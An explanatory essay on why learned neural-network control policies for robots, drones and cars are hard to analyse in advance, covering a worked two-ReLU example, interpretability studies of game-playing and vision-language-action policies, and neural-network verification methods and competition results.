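# Why learned control policies are hard to analyse in advance, and what this means for testing and monitoring them

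## What is a learned control policy, and what does it mean to analyse one in advance?

A control policy is a rule that turns what a machine senses into what it does next. A thermostat uses a very simple one, which turns the heating on below the set temperature and off above it. Robots, cars, drones and aircraft need more elaborate rules, and control engineers traditionally wrote these by hand, as formulas whose consequences they could work out on paper. In a learned control policy, the rule is a neural network, a long chain of multiplications, additions and simple non-linear steps. Engineers choose the network's shape and how to train it, but the training process sets its numerical weights.

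The plant is the physical system that the policy steers, together with the laws of its motion. Policy and plant act on each other in a circle: a sensor reading goes in, a command comes out, the plant moves, and the next reading depends on where it moved to. This circle is the closed loop. One complete run of it on a task, in simulation or on hardware, is a rollout. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, write the probability of a rollout as a product, where o stands for an observation, a for an action, and the numbers count the steps:

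p(o0) × π(a0 | o0) × p(o1 | o0, a0) × π(a1 | o1) × p(o2 | o1, a1) × …

The factors marked π come from the policy, and those marked p come from the plant and its surroundings. So even complete knowledge of the network would not be enough to determine how the machine behaves, because about half of the factors come from outside the network.

Learned policies vary widely in size. A network of four hidden layers with 32 units each flies the small drone in *How to Model Your Crazyflie Brushless* (2026). The policy in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) controls robots in tasks such as packing phones. It takes in images from several cameras, the robot's joint positions and an instruction in words, and returns a batch of future movements.

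### Learning by imitation and by reinforcement

In imitation learning, people demonstrate the task, often by steering the robot remotely, and training adjusts the network's weights until its outputs resemble what the demonstrators did. Demonstrations mostly contain the situations a competent person gets into, and this limits the method. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a small error puts a car in a situation that is rare in the training data, where the outputs are worse, and the errors compound until the car leaves its route or hits something. Amin and colleagues point out that a policy that only copies can at best do as well as its demonstrations.

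In reinforcement learning, the policy attempts the task, a reward function scores the attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make higher-scoring actions more likely. Much of this happens in simulation, where crashes do no damage. *FastDSAC* (2026) trained walking policies entirely in simulation and then ran them on a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. In an extreme case, *Crazyflow* (2026), which presents a fast drone simulator, threw a real drone into the air, trained a policy for it in under half a second, and loaded the weights before the drone hit the ground. The drone recovered in 17 of 20 throws. Nobody could have examined the policy before the throw, because it did not exist until the drone was in the air.

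Large robot policies often combine the two methods. Amin and colleagues first trained a policy on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, then let the robot practise. People labelled each attempt as a success or a failure and sometimes stepped in to correct it. A second network learned to estimate how far the robot was from finishing, and the policy learned to favour actions that improved on the estimate. On some of the hardest tasks, this roughly halved the failure rate.

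### Specifications, proof, testing and monitoring

Judging whether a policy is safe requires a specification, which states precisely what the policy must do or avoid. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives the example that two aircraft must never be both less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically. This is a closed-loop property, meaning that it applies to a whole run, and it involves the other aircraft as much as the one under control. An open-loop property concerns only a single output of the network for a given set of inputs, for instance that the steering command never exceeds some angle.

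In the strict sense, analysing a policy in advance means showing, from a description of the policy and the plant, that every run from a given set of starting states meets the specification. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) defines formal verification (mathematical proof, usually by computer) in this way. Such a proof is strong because it covers every run from those states, but it applies to a model of the plant, and a real robot with a worn gearbox may not match that model.

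In testing, the tester runs the system on some of the possible cases and observes what happens. A single failing run refutes the claim that every run is safe, but no number of passing runs proves it unless there are few enough cases to try them all. Tests can estimate how often the policy succeeds. *Learning from Fleet Experience* reports success rates between 93.3% and 99.2% on five tasks, with 120 trials per task on robots that had supplied none of the training data. The highest rate corresponds to one failure in 120 trials. These rates measure how often the policy succeeded under those conditions and can't be used to predict which later runs will fail.

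A runtime monitor is a program that tracks a system during operation and warns when the system is failing or about to fail. It needs to assess only the current run, rather than all possible runs, but a warning is of little use unless there is still time to act on it. *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, treats proof, testing and monitoring within one framework, and a developer can use all three on the same machine.

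### A system small enough to settle by hand

Consider a plant whose state is a single number x, say the distance of a machine from where it ought to be. At each step the policy chooses a push u, and the state one step later, written x', is

x' = 1.2x + u.

Without a push, the distance grows by a fifth every step. The hand-written policy u = −0.5x changes this to x' = 1.2x − 0.5x = 0.7x. After n steps the state is 0.7ⁿ times its starting value, and since 0.7 is less than 1, it shrinks toward zero from any start. This is a complete analysis in advance because it covers every possible run without anyone having to try one.

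Real motors have limits, however. Suppose the push must stay between −1 and 1, so that the policy delivers −0.5x when it can and the nearest permitted value when it cannot. A network with two ReLUs computes this exactly. (A ReLU is a unit that passes positive numbers on and turns negative ones into zero.) With z = −0.5x,

u = ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z − 1) − 1.

When z is between −1 and 1, the ReLU of z + 1 returns z + 1 and the ReLU of z − 1 returns zero, so u = (z + 1) − 0 − 1 = z. When z is above 1, both ReLUs return their inputs, so u = (z + 1) − (z − 1) − 1 = 1. When z is below −1, both return zero, so u = −1.

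As long as |x| is at most 2, then, the network agrees with the hand-written formula and the state shrinks by the factor 0.7. Above 2 the push is stuck at −1 and the state follows x' = 1.2x − 1. Subtracting 5 from both sides gives

x' − 5 = 1.2(x − 5),

which means that the gap between the state and 5 widens by a fifth at every step, on whichever side of 5 the run began. A run that starts between 2 and 5 slides downwards until it drops below 2, and the factor 0.7 takes it to zero from there. A run that starts above 5 climbs for ever. At exactly 5 the state stays put, because the drift there is 0.2 × 5 = 1, just what the strongest push can cancel. Negative values of x behave as the mirror image.

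| Step | Start at 1 | Start at 4 | Start at 4.9 | Start at 5.1 | Start at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 4.90 | 5.10 | 6.00 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 2.51 | 4.75 | 5.25 | 7.49 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.49 | 4.38 | 5.62 | 11.19 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 1.26 | 8.83 | 43.34 |

Suppose a tester does not know the formula and starts every run between −2 and 2. The state is multiplied by 0.7 at each step, as under the hand-written policy, so even a million runs would all pass without revealing the limit at 5. Starting closer to the limit helps only if the runs are long enough. After ten steps, runs that start at 4.9 and 5.1 have reached only 4.38 and 5.62, so a short run may not show that the first will recover and the second will not. A monitor that waited for |x| to pass 5 would warn too late, since no permitted push can bring the state back from there.

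The limit depends on the plant as well as the network. If the plant's factor were 1.1 instead of 1.2, the same two ReLUs with the same weights would bring the state back from anywhere below 10. In both cases u stays between −1 and 1 for every input, but this open-loop property doesn't determine where the runs end up.

### Two senses of "black box"

People often say that learned policies are black boxes, and the phrase covers two rather different situations.

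In the older sense, a black box is a system that observers can send inputs to and record outputs from, but cannot take apart. *Building the Observer into the System* (2014) takes this definition from classical cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control and communication. Today, the usual reason outsiders cannot look inside is commercial secrecy. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) mentions COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate how likely a person is to reoffend. Outsiders cannot inspect it, although its documentation indicates that it is simple enough to understand.

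In the other situation, people can inspect the system, but doing so does not help them understand it. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) observes that an AI system's hardware does not prevent inspection, but that it is still hard to know how the system does its work because its developers had only limited influence on how it came to solve the problem. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) includes both situations in its definition of a black box, which can be a function that is proprietary or one that is "too complicated for any human to comprehend", and places deep learning models in the second group.

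The distinction matters because access can remedy secrecy but not complexity. A licence or a court order can end secrecy, but publishing every weight of a large policy does not make it less complex. Doboszewski and Elder note that complexity affects all users equally, so it must also affect the company that trained the policy. The two-ReLU network is a black box to a tester who can only run it from small x, but only because the tester lacks access. With the formula, the tester could work out the network's behaviour in a few lines of algebra. The owner of a large policy already has the formula, but the policy is still too complex to analyse this way.

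Corso and colleagues call a system a black box if its model is either unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly. Combining these two cases doesn't matter for their purpose, since the methods they survey need only inputs and outputs. Still, the owner of an opaque network is better placed than the observer in cybernetics, because the owner can copy the network, replay a run exactly, feed it any input and record every intermediate value.

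### The argument from opacity to testing and monitoring

Several authors move from the difficulty of analysis to the need for something else. Corso and colleagues hold that networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large for proofs that work on small ones, and that black-box validation is often the only feasible option for large, complex systems. *Approximate methods for validating autonomous systems in simulation*, a Stanford thesis, adds that failures are too rare to rely on physical tests, which leaves simulation. For Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, the opacity of modern robot policies hides whether they are operating where their training supports reliable behaviour, and so methods that watch them during deployment are essential. Put together and spelled out, the reasoning is roughly this:

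1. Many of the policies that developers want to use in open-ended conditions are large neural networks with learned weights.
2. For such a network in closed loop with a realistic plant, nobody can establish in advance that every run will meet the specification, whether by reading the weights or by automated proof.
3. Where failures can injure people or do costly damage, users need some ground for confidence in the machine.
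4. Apart from analysis in advance, the only grounds are observation of runs before deployment, which is testing, and observation of the run in progress, which is monitoring.
5. Therefore, confidence in large learned policies must come from testing and monitoring.

The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which requires that proofs about the network be out of reach. The fact that no human can comprehend a network is not a good reason to accept this, because a computer can work through far more cases than a person could follow. Whether proofs are out of reach depends on the size of the network, the plant, the specification and the tools available at the time. Guan and colleagues report that formal verification remains much less developed than benchmarking for driving policies with high-dimensional inputs. This supports the premise for those policies at present, but does not show that it must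 stay true.

Another objection to premise 4 is that it leaves out ways of changing the system to make analysis possible again. An engineer might train a policy that is easier to analyse, or let the network only propose actions while a simpler layer checks them against rules. Guan and colleagues describe such layers as compatible with end-to-end learning. A proof about the layer might then provide some of the assurance needed, even though the network stays opaque.

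Doboszewski and Elder argue that observed performance can justify confidence in an algorithm that nobody understands. They draw on computational reliabilism, the view that people may trust an algorithm if it yields trustworthy results most of the time, whatever goes on inside it. They add the condition that other methods must provide independent checks on the results. Astronomers can compare several reconstructions of the same black hole before they publish, but a policy steering a car has to act before anyone could make such a comparison. Yielding trustworthy results "most of the time" is also a low standard for a policy that flies an aircraft.

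Finally, the "must" in the conclusion can mean that testing and monitoring are necessary or that they will be enough. The premises support at most the first reading. The tester who stayed between −2 and 2 had good reason to test, having no analysis, but would not have found the limit at 5 even after a million passing runs in that range.

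## Why do a policy's weights not show what it will do?

The owner of a large policy can print out every weight in it, but this helps little in predicting what the policy will do. The reason is easiest to see in the network with two ReLUs, which has few enough weights to follow one at a time.

An activation pattern lists which ReLUs are on and which are off for a given input. This network has two ReLUs, so four patterns are conceivable, but only three occur, because z − 1 cannot be positive while z + 1 is negative. These three match the cases in the earlier calculation, where the push is 1, −1 or −0.5x. Under any one pattern, each ReLU either copies its input or returns zero, and copying, multiplying by fixed weights and adding can only produce a linear rule. Every ReLU network therefore divides its inputs into regions, one for each pattern that occurs, and follows a single linear rule in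 each region.

Now suppose that training had set one weight slightly differently, so that the output of ReLU(z + 1) counts for only 0.9 of its value:

u = 0.9 × ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z − 1) − 1.

When x is above 2, that unit is off and the weight has no effect, so the machine still runs away from any start above 5. Between −2 and 2 the rule becomes u = −0.45x − 0.1, and the machine comes to rest at −0.4 instead of zero. Below −2 the rule becomes u = 0.05x + 0.9, and the machine runs away from any start below −3.6 instead of −5. Changing one weight has moved the resting point and the lower limit but not the upper limit. Working this out from the number 0.9 also required all the other weights, the plant's factor of 1.2 and a separate calculation for every region.

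### Counting the rules

A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ activation patterns, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and a weight can affect the rule in every region where its unit is on. Real networks use far fewer patterns. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) proves an upper bound on the average number of regions in networks with random weights. The bound is roughly Nⁿ/n!, where N is the number of ReLUs and n the number of inputs, and it does not grow with the number of layers. Hanin and Rolnick explain that a network can use very many patterns only if its units switch on and off repeatedly as the input changes, which takes either very steep or very well-coordinated responses. Random starting weights rarely provide these, and training does not seem to produce them. When they trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, the number of regions in two-dimensional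 slices of the input space fell slightly, recovered and never rose sharply.

For 300 ReLUs, the bound gives these numbers:

| Number of inputs | Regions, at most about |
|---|---|
| 1 | 300 |
| 2 | 45,000 |
| 5 | 2 × 10¹⁰ |
| 12 | 10²¹ |
| 300 or more | 2 × 10⁹⁰ |

This bound helps a lot when a policy has only one or two inputs. But it takes twelve numbers to describe a drone's position, orientation and speeds, and with twelve inputs the bound is about 10²¹ rules, far too many for anyone to read. Once the inputs outnumber the ReLUs, as they easily do with a camera, the bound goes back up to the full 2³⁰⁰.

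*Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2022) presents an exact algorithm for listing all the linear regions of a small control network. For larger networks, Serra and Ramalingam (2018) call this enumeration prohibitive in *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks* and estimate the number of regions by sampling. Even with a complete list, most of the work would remain, because an engineer or a computer would still have to follow the runs from region to region. The next section discusses how much computation following them takes.

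*Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that training raises the density of regions only moderately, and that the density falls along the evolving policy's own runs. A single run may therefore use rather few rules. An engineer can list them once the run is over, but listing them beforehand would require knowing where the run will go.

### What grows with scale

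In the two-ReLU network, the regions had a physical meaning, since x above 2 meant that the machine was far from its place. Regions lose this clear meaning when the input is a camera image. Even a picture of 64 by 64 pixels, which is tiny for a robot's camera, consists of 12,288 numbers, because each pixel has three colour values. "A child is standing in the road" doesn't correspond to a simple range of values for any of these numbers. An engineer who had the linear rule for a region would usually have no way to tell which situations the region contained.

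Many policies also have a memory. One network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban runs its three layers three times before every move and carries its internal state from one move to the next. The same picture can therefore lead to different moves, depending on what came before it. Anyone analysing such a network has to consider sequences of inputs rather than single inputs.

The largest robot policies are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. Developers build them by further training a network that has already learned from images and text, so that it produces movements. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) examined five VLAs with between 450 million and 7 billion weights. One of them, π0.5, is an earlier relative of the policy that Amin and colleagues trained. It has about 3 billion weights and two parts. The vision-language part processes the camera images and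 the instruction. The smaller "action expert" starts from random noise and refines it in ten passes into a batch of movements. *RoboIRS* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recorded the action expert's activations, which are the intermediate values it computes. A run of 30 steps produced about 55 million of them. Models of this type also multiply activations by one another, so a patchwork of linear rules does not describe them exactly.

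Manganaris and colleagues observe that learned policies became useful by growing more complex, but that this complexity also seems to limit how much confidence anyone can have in them. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) contrasts them with classical robotics, where engineers start from explicit models of the robot's geometry, motion and control, which they can inspect.

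### Networks that play games

Parts of a policy's internals may still be readable. Interpretability researchers look for structure in a network's activations and weights, and have found a good deal of it in some policies.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network of 3.5 million weights trained to steer an agent through mazes to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the empty corner. A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations covering the image of the maze. Mini and colleagues looked at images of these grids and found 11 channels with high activations at the cheese's location.

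They tested this by replacing the values in these channels with those from another maze. If the channels carry the position of the cheese, the replacement should change the agent's move when the cheese is somewhere else in the other maze, and should rarely matter when it is in the same place. Across 200 mazes, it changed the most likely move at the fork between cheese and corner in 40% of cases when the cheese was elsewhere, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Setting just one of the 32,768 activations at this depth to a high value often sent the agent to the matching spot in the maze.

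The researchers correctly predicted most of the effect of swapping the channels. They worked out other parts of the account later or not at all. They found the channels by eye and tuned the size of their edits by hand. Adding a set of values associated with the corner drew the agent there, but to their surprise, subtracting the same values did not keep it away. Moving the real cheese redirected the agent more reliably than any edit, so the network must have contained other cheese-tracking parts they had not found.

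Mini and colleagues used a simple statistical model, rather than the network's internals, to predict whether the agent would reach the cheese. The model used three distances in the maze, such as the distance from the cheese to the fork. On held-out mazes, it was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always predicting success. The model was built from about 5,000 recorded runs, so the predictions depended on testing the agent first.

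In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares, and one wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined a network that had learned the game by reinforcement learning, with no planning program built in. They chose in advance two things that a planner might track for every square: the side from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. They then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that use a weighted sum of the network's activations, to predict each one. The probes predicted both far better than similar classifiers given only the board.

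A probe can succeed even if the network does not use what the probe finds, so Bush and colleagues also edited the activations to make the agent take a longer route than usual. They tested edits to the agent's own route on 200 hand-built levels and edits to a box's route on another 200. Depending on the layer, the edits worked in 90% to 99% of cases for the agent and 56% to 81% for the box, while edits in random directions averaged no more than 34%. The researchers had predicted what the probes would find and how the edits would change behaviour, but they based their description of how the network plans, by searching forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, on examples they looked at afterwards.

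Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then found much of this search in the weights of a closely related network. They inspected its 96 channels by hand and found 59 in which high values mark the path a box or the agent is going to take. Certain weights extend such a path one square at a time. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it. When the researchers wiped what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of solved levels fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels.

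Taufeeque and colleagues also used this account to change the network's behaviour. The network had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, but it solved a 40 by 40 level after they multiplied the path-lengthening weights by 1.4 so that longer paths would hold together. They concluded that the agent takes whichever path connects first, even if it is longer, and used this to make it choose the longer of two paths. Of the studies described here, this one comes closest to working out behaviour from the weights. Still, they could not label 21 channels, and their results show what the network does after a deliberate change, not which ordinary levels it will fail.

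Sokoban is also unusually easy to study, for three reasons that don't apply to a robot's surroundings. Nothing moves unless the agent moves it, the whole board is visible, and the network's layers keep the layout of the board, so a researcher can overlay the activations on the squares.

### Inside vision-language-action models

Work on VLAs began with small adjustments. Häon and colleagues fixed the values of selected units in two models, in simulation and on a real robot arm. This changed how fast the arm moved and how high it lifted things. Grant and colleagues intervened more drastically. They recorded a policy's activations during one task, then wrote them over its activations while it faced a different scene with a different instruction. In 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes, π0.5 moved as it had in the recorded task.

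The figures for two other models were much lower, at 52.1% for SmolVLA and 57.0% for GR00T N1.5. In control runs on π0.5, random values of the same size scored about 50% on a comparable measure, so these averages are weak evidence of an effect. (SmolVLA's average does hide a difference between 78.6% for its action expert and 25.6% for its vision-language part.)

In tests on a real robot arm, the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its position in the recorded task, then wrote in the old activations. In all 50 runs the arm went to the old position. It picked up the wrong block if one was there, and otherwise closed on empty air. Grant and colleagues conclude that these policies store movements tied to fixed coordinates, and that this explains why they fail in benchmarks when someone moves an object.

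Part of this result probably follows from the set-up. Overwriting the last two of the action expert's 18 layers leaves very little room for the current camera image to influence the movement, so one would more or less expect a replay of the old movement, even from a policy that normally tracks objects well. Without the overwriting, the same arm did reach for the object in its new place.

Grant and colleagues draw three predictions from their account. The first is that moving objects out of their usual positions should make the policy fail. Benchmark tests had already shown this, so the account explains a known failure. The second is that changing the goal requires changing the part of the network that selects it, which fits experiments in the same study. The third is that more varied training data should weaken the effect of overwriting. Another group's work on individual features supports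 this, and a tenfold change in the number of demonstrations alone made no difference. This third prediction is the most open to being wrong, and it would be worth testing directly on policies with more and less varied training.

Two smaller findings from the study show how easily a policy's activations can mislead an analyst. A linear probe identified the type of instruction the policy had received from its activations with over 99% accuracy. Yet when instructed not to do a task, π0.5 did it anyway in 29 of 30 runs, so its behaviour hardly depended on that information. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), which traces altered instructions through such networks, found no earlier systematic study of the question.

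The other finding concerns sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express activations as combinations of a few features that researchers hope to name. One version, which averaged over the movements in a batch, captured more than 95% of the variation in π0.5's activations. But when Grant and colleagues replaced the policy's activations with this version's reconstruction of them, the success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%, evidently because the few percent it missed included information the robot needed.

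Lei and colleagues study failure most directly. For each of 15 simulated tasks with altered backgrounds or object positions, they collected up to ten successful and ten failed runs of π0.5 and trained linear classifiers on the activations to distinguish the two. Given one moment from a failing stretch and one from a good stretch, the classifiers picked out the failing one about 88% of the time. However, they defined a failing stretch as starting when the robot's hand left the space that successful runs pass through, so the classifiers' examples of failure came from runs that had already gone wrong.

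Lei and colleagues then shifted the activations along the directions that the classifiers had found, and average success rose from 44.4% to 66.2%. Random shifts did not help. The gain is useful, but it doesn't mean that anyone understood the failures. In six of the 15 tasks, the researchers chose by trial to push the activations towards what the classifier associates with failure, although one would expect pushing away from it to help. In one of these tasks, putting milk in a basket, success rose from 19.3% to 72.7%.

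A direction learned under one change of scene also did not always work under another. When the robot was picking up a can of alphabet soup, using a direction learned under a different change lowered success to 46%, from about 59% with no shift. The explanation, found afterwards, was that the robot had been mistaking the soup for butter in one setting and for salad dressing in the other.

### From explanation to forecast

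To replace a test, an explanation of a policy's internal workings would have to predict failures on inputs that nobody has yet run. Researchers could check this by using the explanation to write down in which of a thousand new scenes the policy will fail at a given task, before running them all. For the claim about fixed coordinates, they might predict how many centimetres each object can move before the arm misses it.

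Such a list should predict behaviour better than forecasts that don't use the policy's internals. In the mazes of Mini and colleagues, it would have to beat the 82.4% achieved using three distances, because a list that did worse would add nothing to what an observer could learn from outside. The comparison should also include conditions unlike those in which the researchers developed the list, since the borrowed soup direction did harm after a fairly modest change.

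New kinds of failure are even harder to predict. The classifiers of Lei and colleagues need failed runs to learn from. Agia's method, which traces a policy's successes and failures back to the demonstrations that influenced them most, has the same limitation. It can help a developer clean up the training data, but only after the runs have happened. An account of the policy's mechanism could in principle predict failures without such examples, as the 40 by 40 Sokoban level suggests. But it would have to cover all the parts of the network that matter on the new input, including those nobody has labelled, and it would also need a model of the plant. Developers would still need test runs to establish that its forecasts can be trusted, at least until it had a long enough record of correct ones.

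## How hard is it to prove something about the network alone?

Nobody can read 10²¹ linear rules, but a program called a verifier may be able to prove something about all of them at once. Given a network, a set of inputs and a set of permitted outputs, it tries to establish whether the network gives a permitted output for every input in the set. This is an open-loop property because it doesn't involve the plant.

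For the two-ReLU policy with x between −4 and 4, an engineer might put three questions to a verifier:

- Does the push always stay at or below 1.5?
- Does it always stay at or below 1?
- Does it always stay at or below 0.9?

The true range of the push is −1 to 1, so the answers are yes, yes and no. The input x = −4 gives a push of 1, so it is a counterexample to the claim about 0.9. A sound verifier never reports that a false property is proved, and a complete one always reaches an answer, given enough time. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answered "unknown" would never be wrong.

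### Why the worst case is hard

The most direct method is to check the activation patterns one at a time. Once the pattern is fixed, the network is linear, so searching for an input with a forbidden output becomes a linear program, a system of linear equations and inequalities that computers can solve quickly. But n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ patterns, and each requires its own linear program. At a billion programs per second, checking all 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns of 300 ReLUs would take more than 10⁷³ years.

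In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) described an early verifier that avoided most of this work. They also argued that no method is likely to be fast on every network, because the problem is NP-complete. A problem is in the class NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, however long it took to find. NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class. A fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for all of them, and nobody has found one.

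Their argument turns logic puzzles into networks. In 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, the task is to make each variable true or false so that every clause in a list holds, where a clause offers three alternatives, such as "A or B or not C". Write 1 for true and 0 for false, so that "not C" becomes 1 − C. If the three alternatives have the values q₁, q₂ and q₃, one ReLU is enough to evaluate the clause:

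1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

If all three values in a clause are 0, the ReLU returns 1 and the result is 0, but if at least one is 1, the ReLU returns 0 and the result is 1. A network that adds up these results for all the clauses reaches the number of clauses only if every clause holds. Deciding whether the output can ever get that high therefore solves the puzzle, so a verifier that was fast on all networks would also be fast on all 3-SAT puzzles.

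The original proof had gaps. A network's inputs can take values between 0 and 1, such as 0.5, so Katz and colleagues added a check meant to keep each variable x close to 0 or 1. With 0.1 as the small number in their formula, the check computes ReLU(0.1 − x) + ReLU(x − 0.9) and requires the result to lie between 0 and 0.1. But 0.5 passes, because both ReLUs return zero. For example, the clauses "A or A or A" and "not A or not A or not A" contradict each other, but both give 1 when A = 0.5, so the network accepts a set of clauses that has no solution. Requiring the check to equal exactly 0.1 closes this gap, since only 0 and 1 then pass.

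Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired the proof. They also ruled out a possibility the original had left open, that a counterexample could need numbers with so many digits that it would be slow to check. Their proof guesses the activation pattern. Given the right pattern, one linear program finds a matching input with a manageable number of digits, so all the difficulty is in finding the pattern.

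Sälzer and Lange showed that the problem stays NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. If the number of ReLUs is capped at any fixed value, the computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the rest of the problem, although raising the cap can still increase that time greatly.

These theorems concern the worst case, and a network trained to fly a drone may not resemble one built from a logic puzzle. Reluplex exploited this difference. It treats each ReLU's input and output as separate quantities, lets them temporarily violate the ReLU's rule, and repairs the violations with steps borrowed from the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear programs. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only after repairing the same ReLU five times. On networks with 300 ReLUs from the aircraft collision-avoidance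 system ACAS Xu, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs was enough to settle the rest, though one of their questions still took 50 hours.

### Bounding and splitting

Today's leading verifiers combine two techniques, bound propagation and branch and bound. Bound propagation calculates, layer by layer, limits on the values that each unit can take. The simplest version uses intervals. For the two-ReLU policy with x between −4 and 4, z = −0.5x lies between −2 and 2, and the calculation runs as follows:

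- z + 1 lies between −1 and 3, so its ReLU returns something between 0 and 3.
- z − 1 lies between −3 and 1, so its ReLU returns something between 0 and 1.
- The push u = ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z − 1) − 1 is therefore at most 3 − 0 − 1 = 2 and at least 0 − 1 − 1 = −2.

The result, −2 to 2, contains the true range of −1 to 1, so the method is sound. But the result is twice as wide as the true range because the method combines values that never occur together. ReLU(z + 1) returns 3 only when z is 2, and then ReLU(z − 1) returns 1, not 0. A verifier using these bounds cannot prove that the push stays below 1.5.

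A better version keeps track of how each value depends on z. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, enclose every undecided ReLU between two straight lines. The graph of a ReLU is flat and then rises, so over a given interval it lies below the line that joins its two end points. It also lies above any line through the bend with a slope α between 0 and 1. For the two-ReLU policy this gives

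ReLU(z + 1) ≤ 0.75z + 1.5 and ReLU(z − 1) ≥ α(z − 1),

and hence

u ≤ (0.75 − α)z + 0.5 + α.

With α = 0 or α = 1, the right-hand side reaches 2 for some z between −2 and 2, which is no better than the interval bound. With α = 0.75, z cancels and u is at most 1.25. The same calculation for the lower bound gives −1.25. Xu and colleagues search for good slopes with the kind of gradient method used to train networks, running it on graphics processors, which handle many such calculations at once.

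A limit of 1.25 proves that the push never exceeds 1.5, without the verifier having looked at a single activation pattern. It does not prove that the push never exceeds 1. For that, the verifier has to split the problem. Fixing both ReLUs gives four cases:

| ReLU(z + 1) | ReLU(z − 1) | Values of x | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | −4 to −2 | 1 |
| on | off | −2 to 2 | −0.5x |
| off | off | 2 to 4 | −1 |
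| off | on | none | none |

The three cases that can occur give a range of exactly −1 to 1, which proves the property.

Branch and bound tries to reach the same answer with fewer cases. It splits one ReLU into its on and off cases, computes new bounds for each, and splits further only the cases that the bounds don't settle. Suppose it splits ReLU(z − 1). If this ReLU is on, z is at least 1, so ReLU(z + 1) must also be on, z cancels, and the push is 1. If it is off, z is at most 1 and the push is ReLU(z + 1) − 1, which lies between −1 and 1. One split is enough, because the bounds settle the second case without splitting ReLU(z + 1). On a large network, this can save a huge number of cases.

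Meanwhile, the verifier tries individual inputs. Any input that breaks the property ends the search, so guesses that take little compute are enough here, as *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) explains. For example, trying x = −4 would immediately disprove the claim that the push never exceeds 0.9. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, showed that several earlier verification methods are special cases of branch and bound, differing in how they split and how they bound.

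The fourth pattern, with ReLU(z + 1) off and ReLU(z − 1) on, is impossible, but the verifier has to detect this. Under that pattern, the formula for the push becomes −z, which reaches 2 when z is −2. A verifier that missed the contradiction could never settle the case, because there are no more ReLUs to split. Xu and colleagues point out that bound propagation alone can miss such contradictions, which makes the procedure incomplete. They therefore use a linear-program solver to check for them, but only where this is unavoidable. On their benchmarks, the method ran about 30 times as fast as a basic version that solved a linear program for every case.

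### What verifiers settled in 2026

The best measure of what verification tools can currently do is a yearly competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on 13 tools, with 24 benchmarks in the regular track and six in the extended track. For the previous year, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report seven ranked tools, 16 regular benchmarks and nine extended ones. Each benchmark is a set of questions, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit.

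The winner, α,β-CROWN, builds on the method of Xu and colleagues. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 regular questions, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. PyRAT came third with 2,679.

One entry shows roughly how much the splitting contributes. SuperSimple looks for counterexamples and propagates bounds, but never splits. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far behind the winner, but only 544 proofs. (It also took part in fewer benchmarks, which explains some of the difference.)

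Verification tools have improved a lot since 2017. The ACAS Xu question that took Reluplex 50 hours is one of 186 on those networks, and three tools can now answer each of the 186 within 116 seconds, though on faster hardware. Another benchmark consists of 100 networks built from 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables, as in the NP-completeness proof, and four tools solved all 100. Tools can evidently solve many problems of moderate size even though the general problem is NP-complete.

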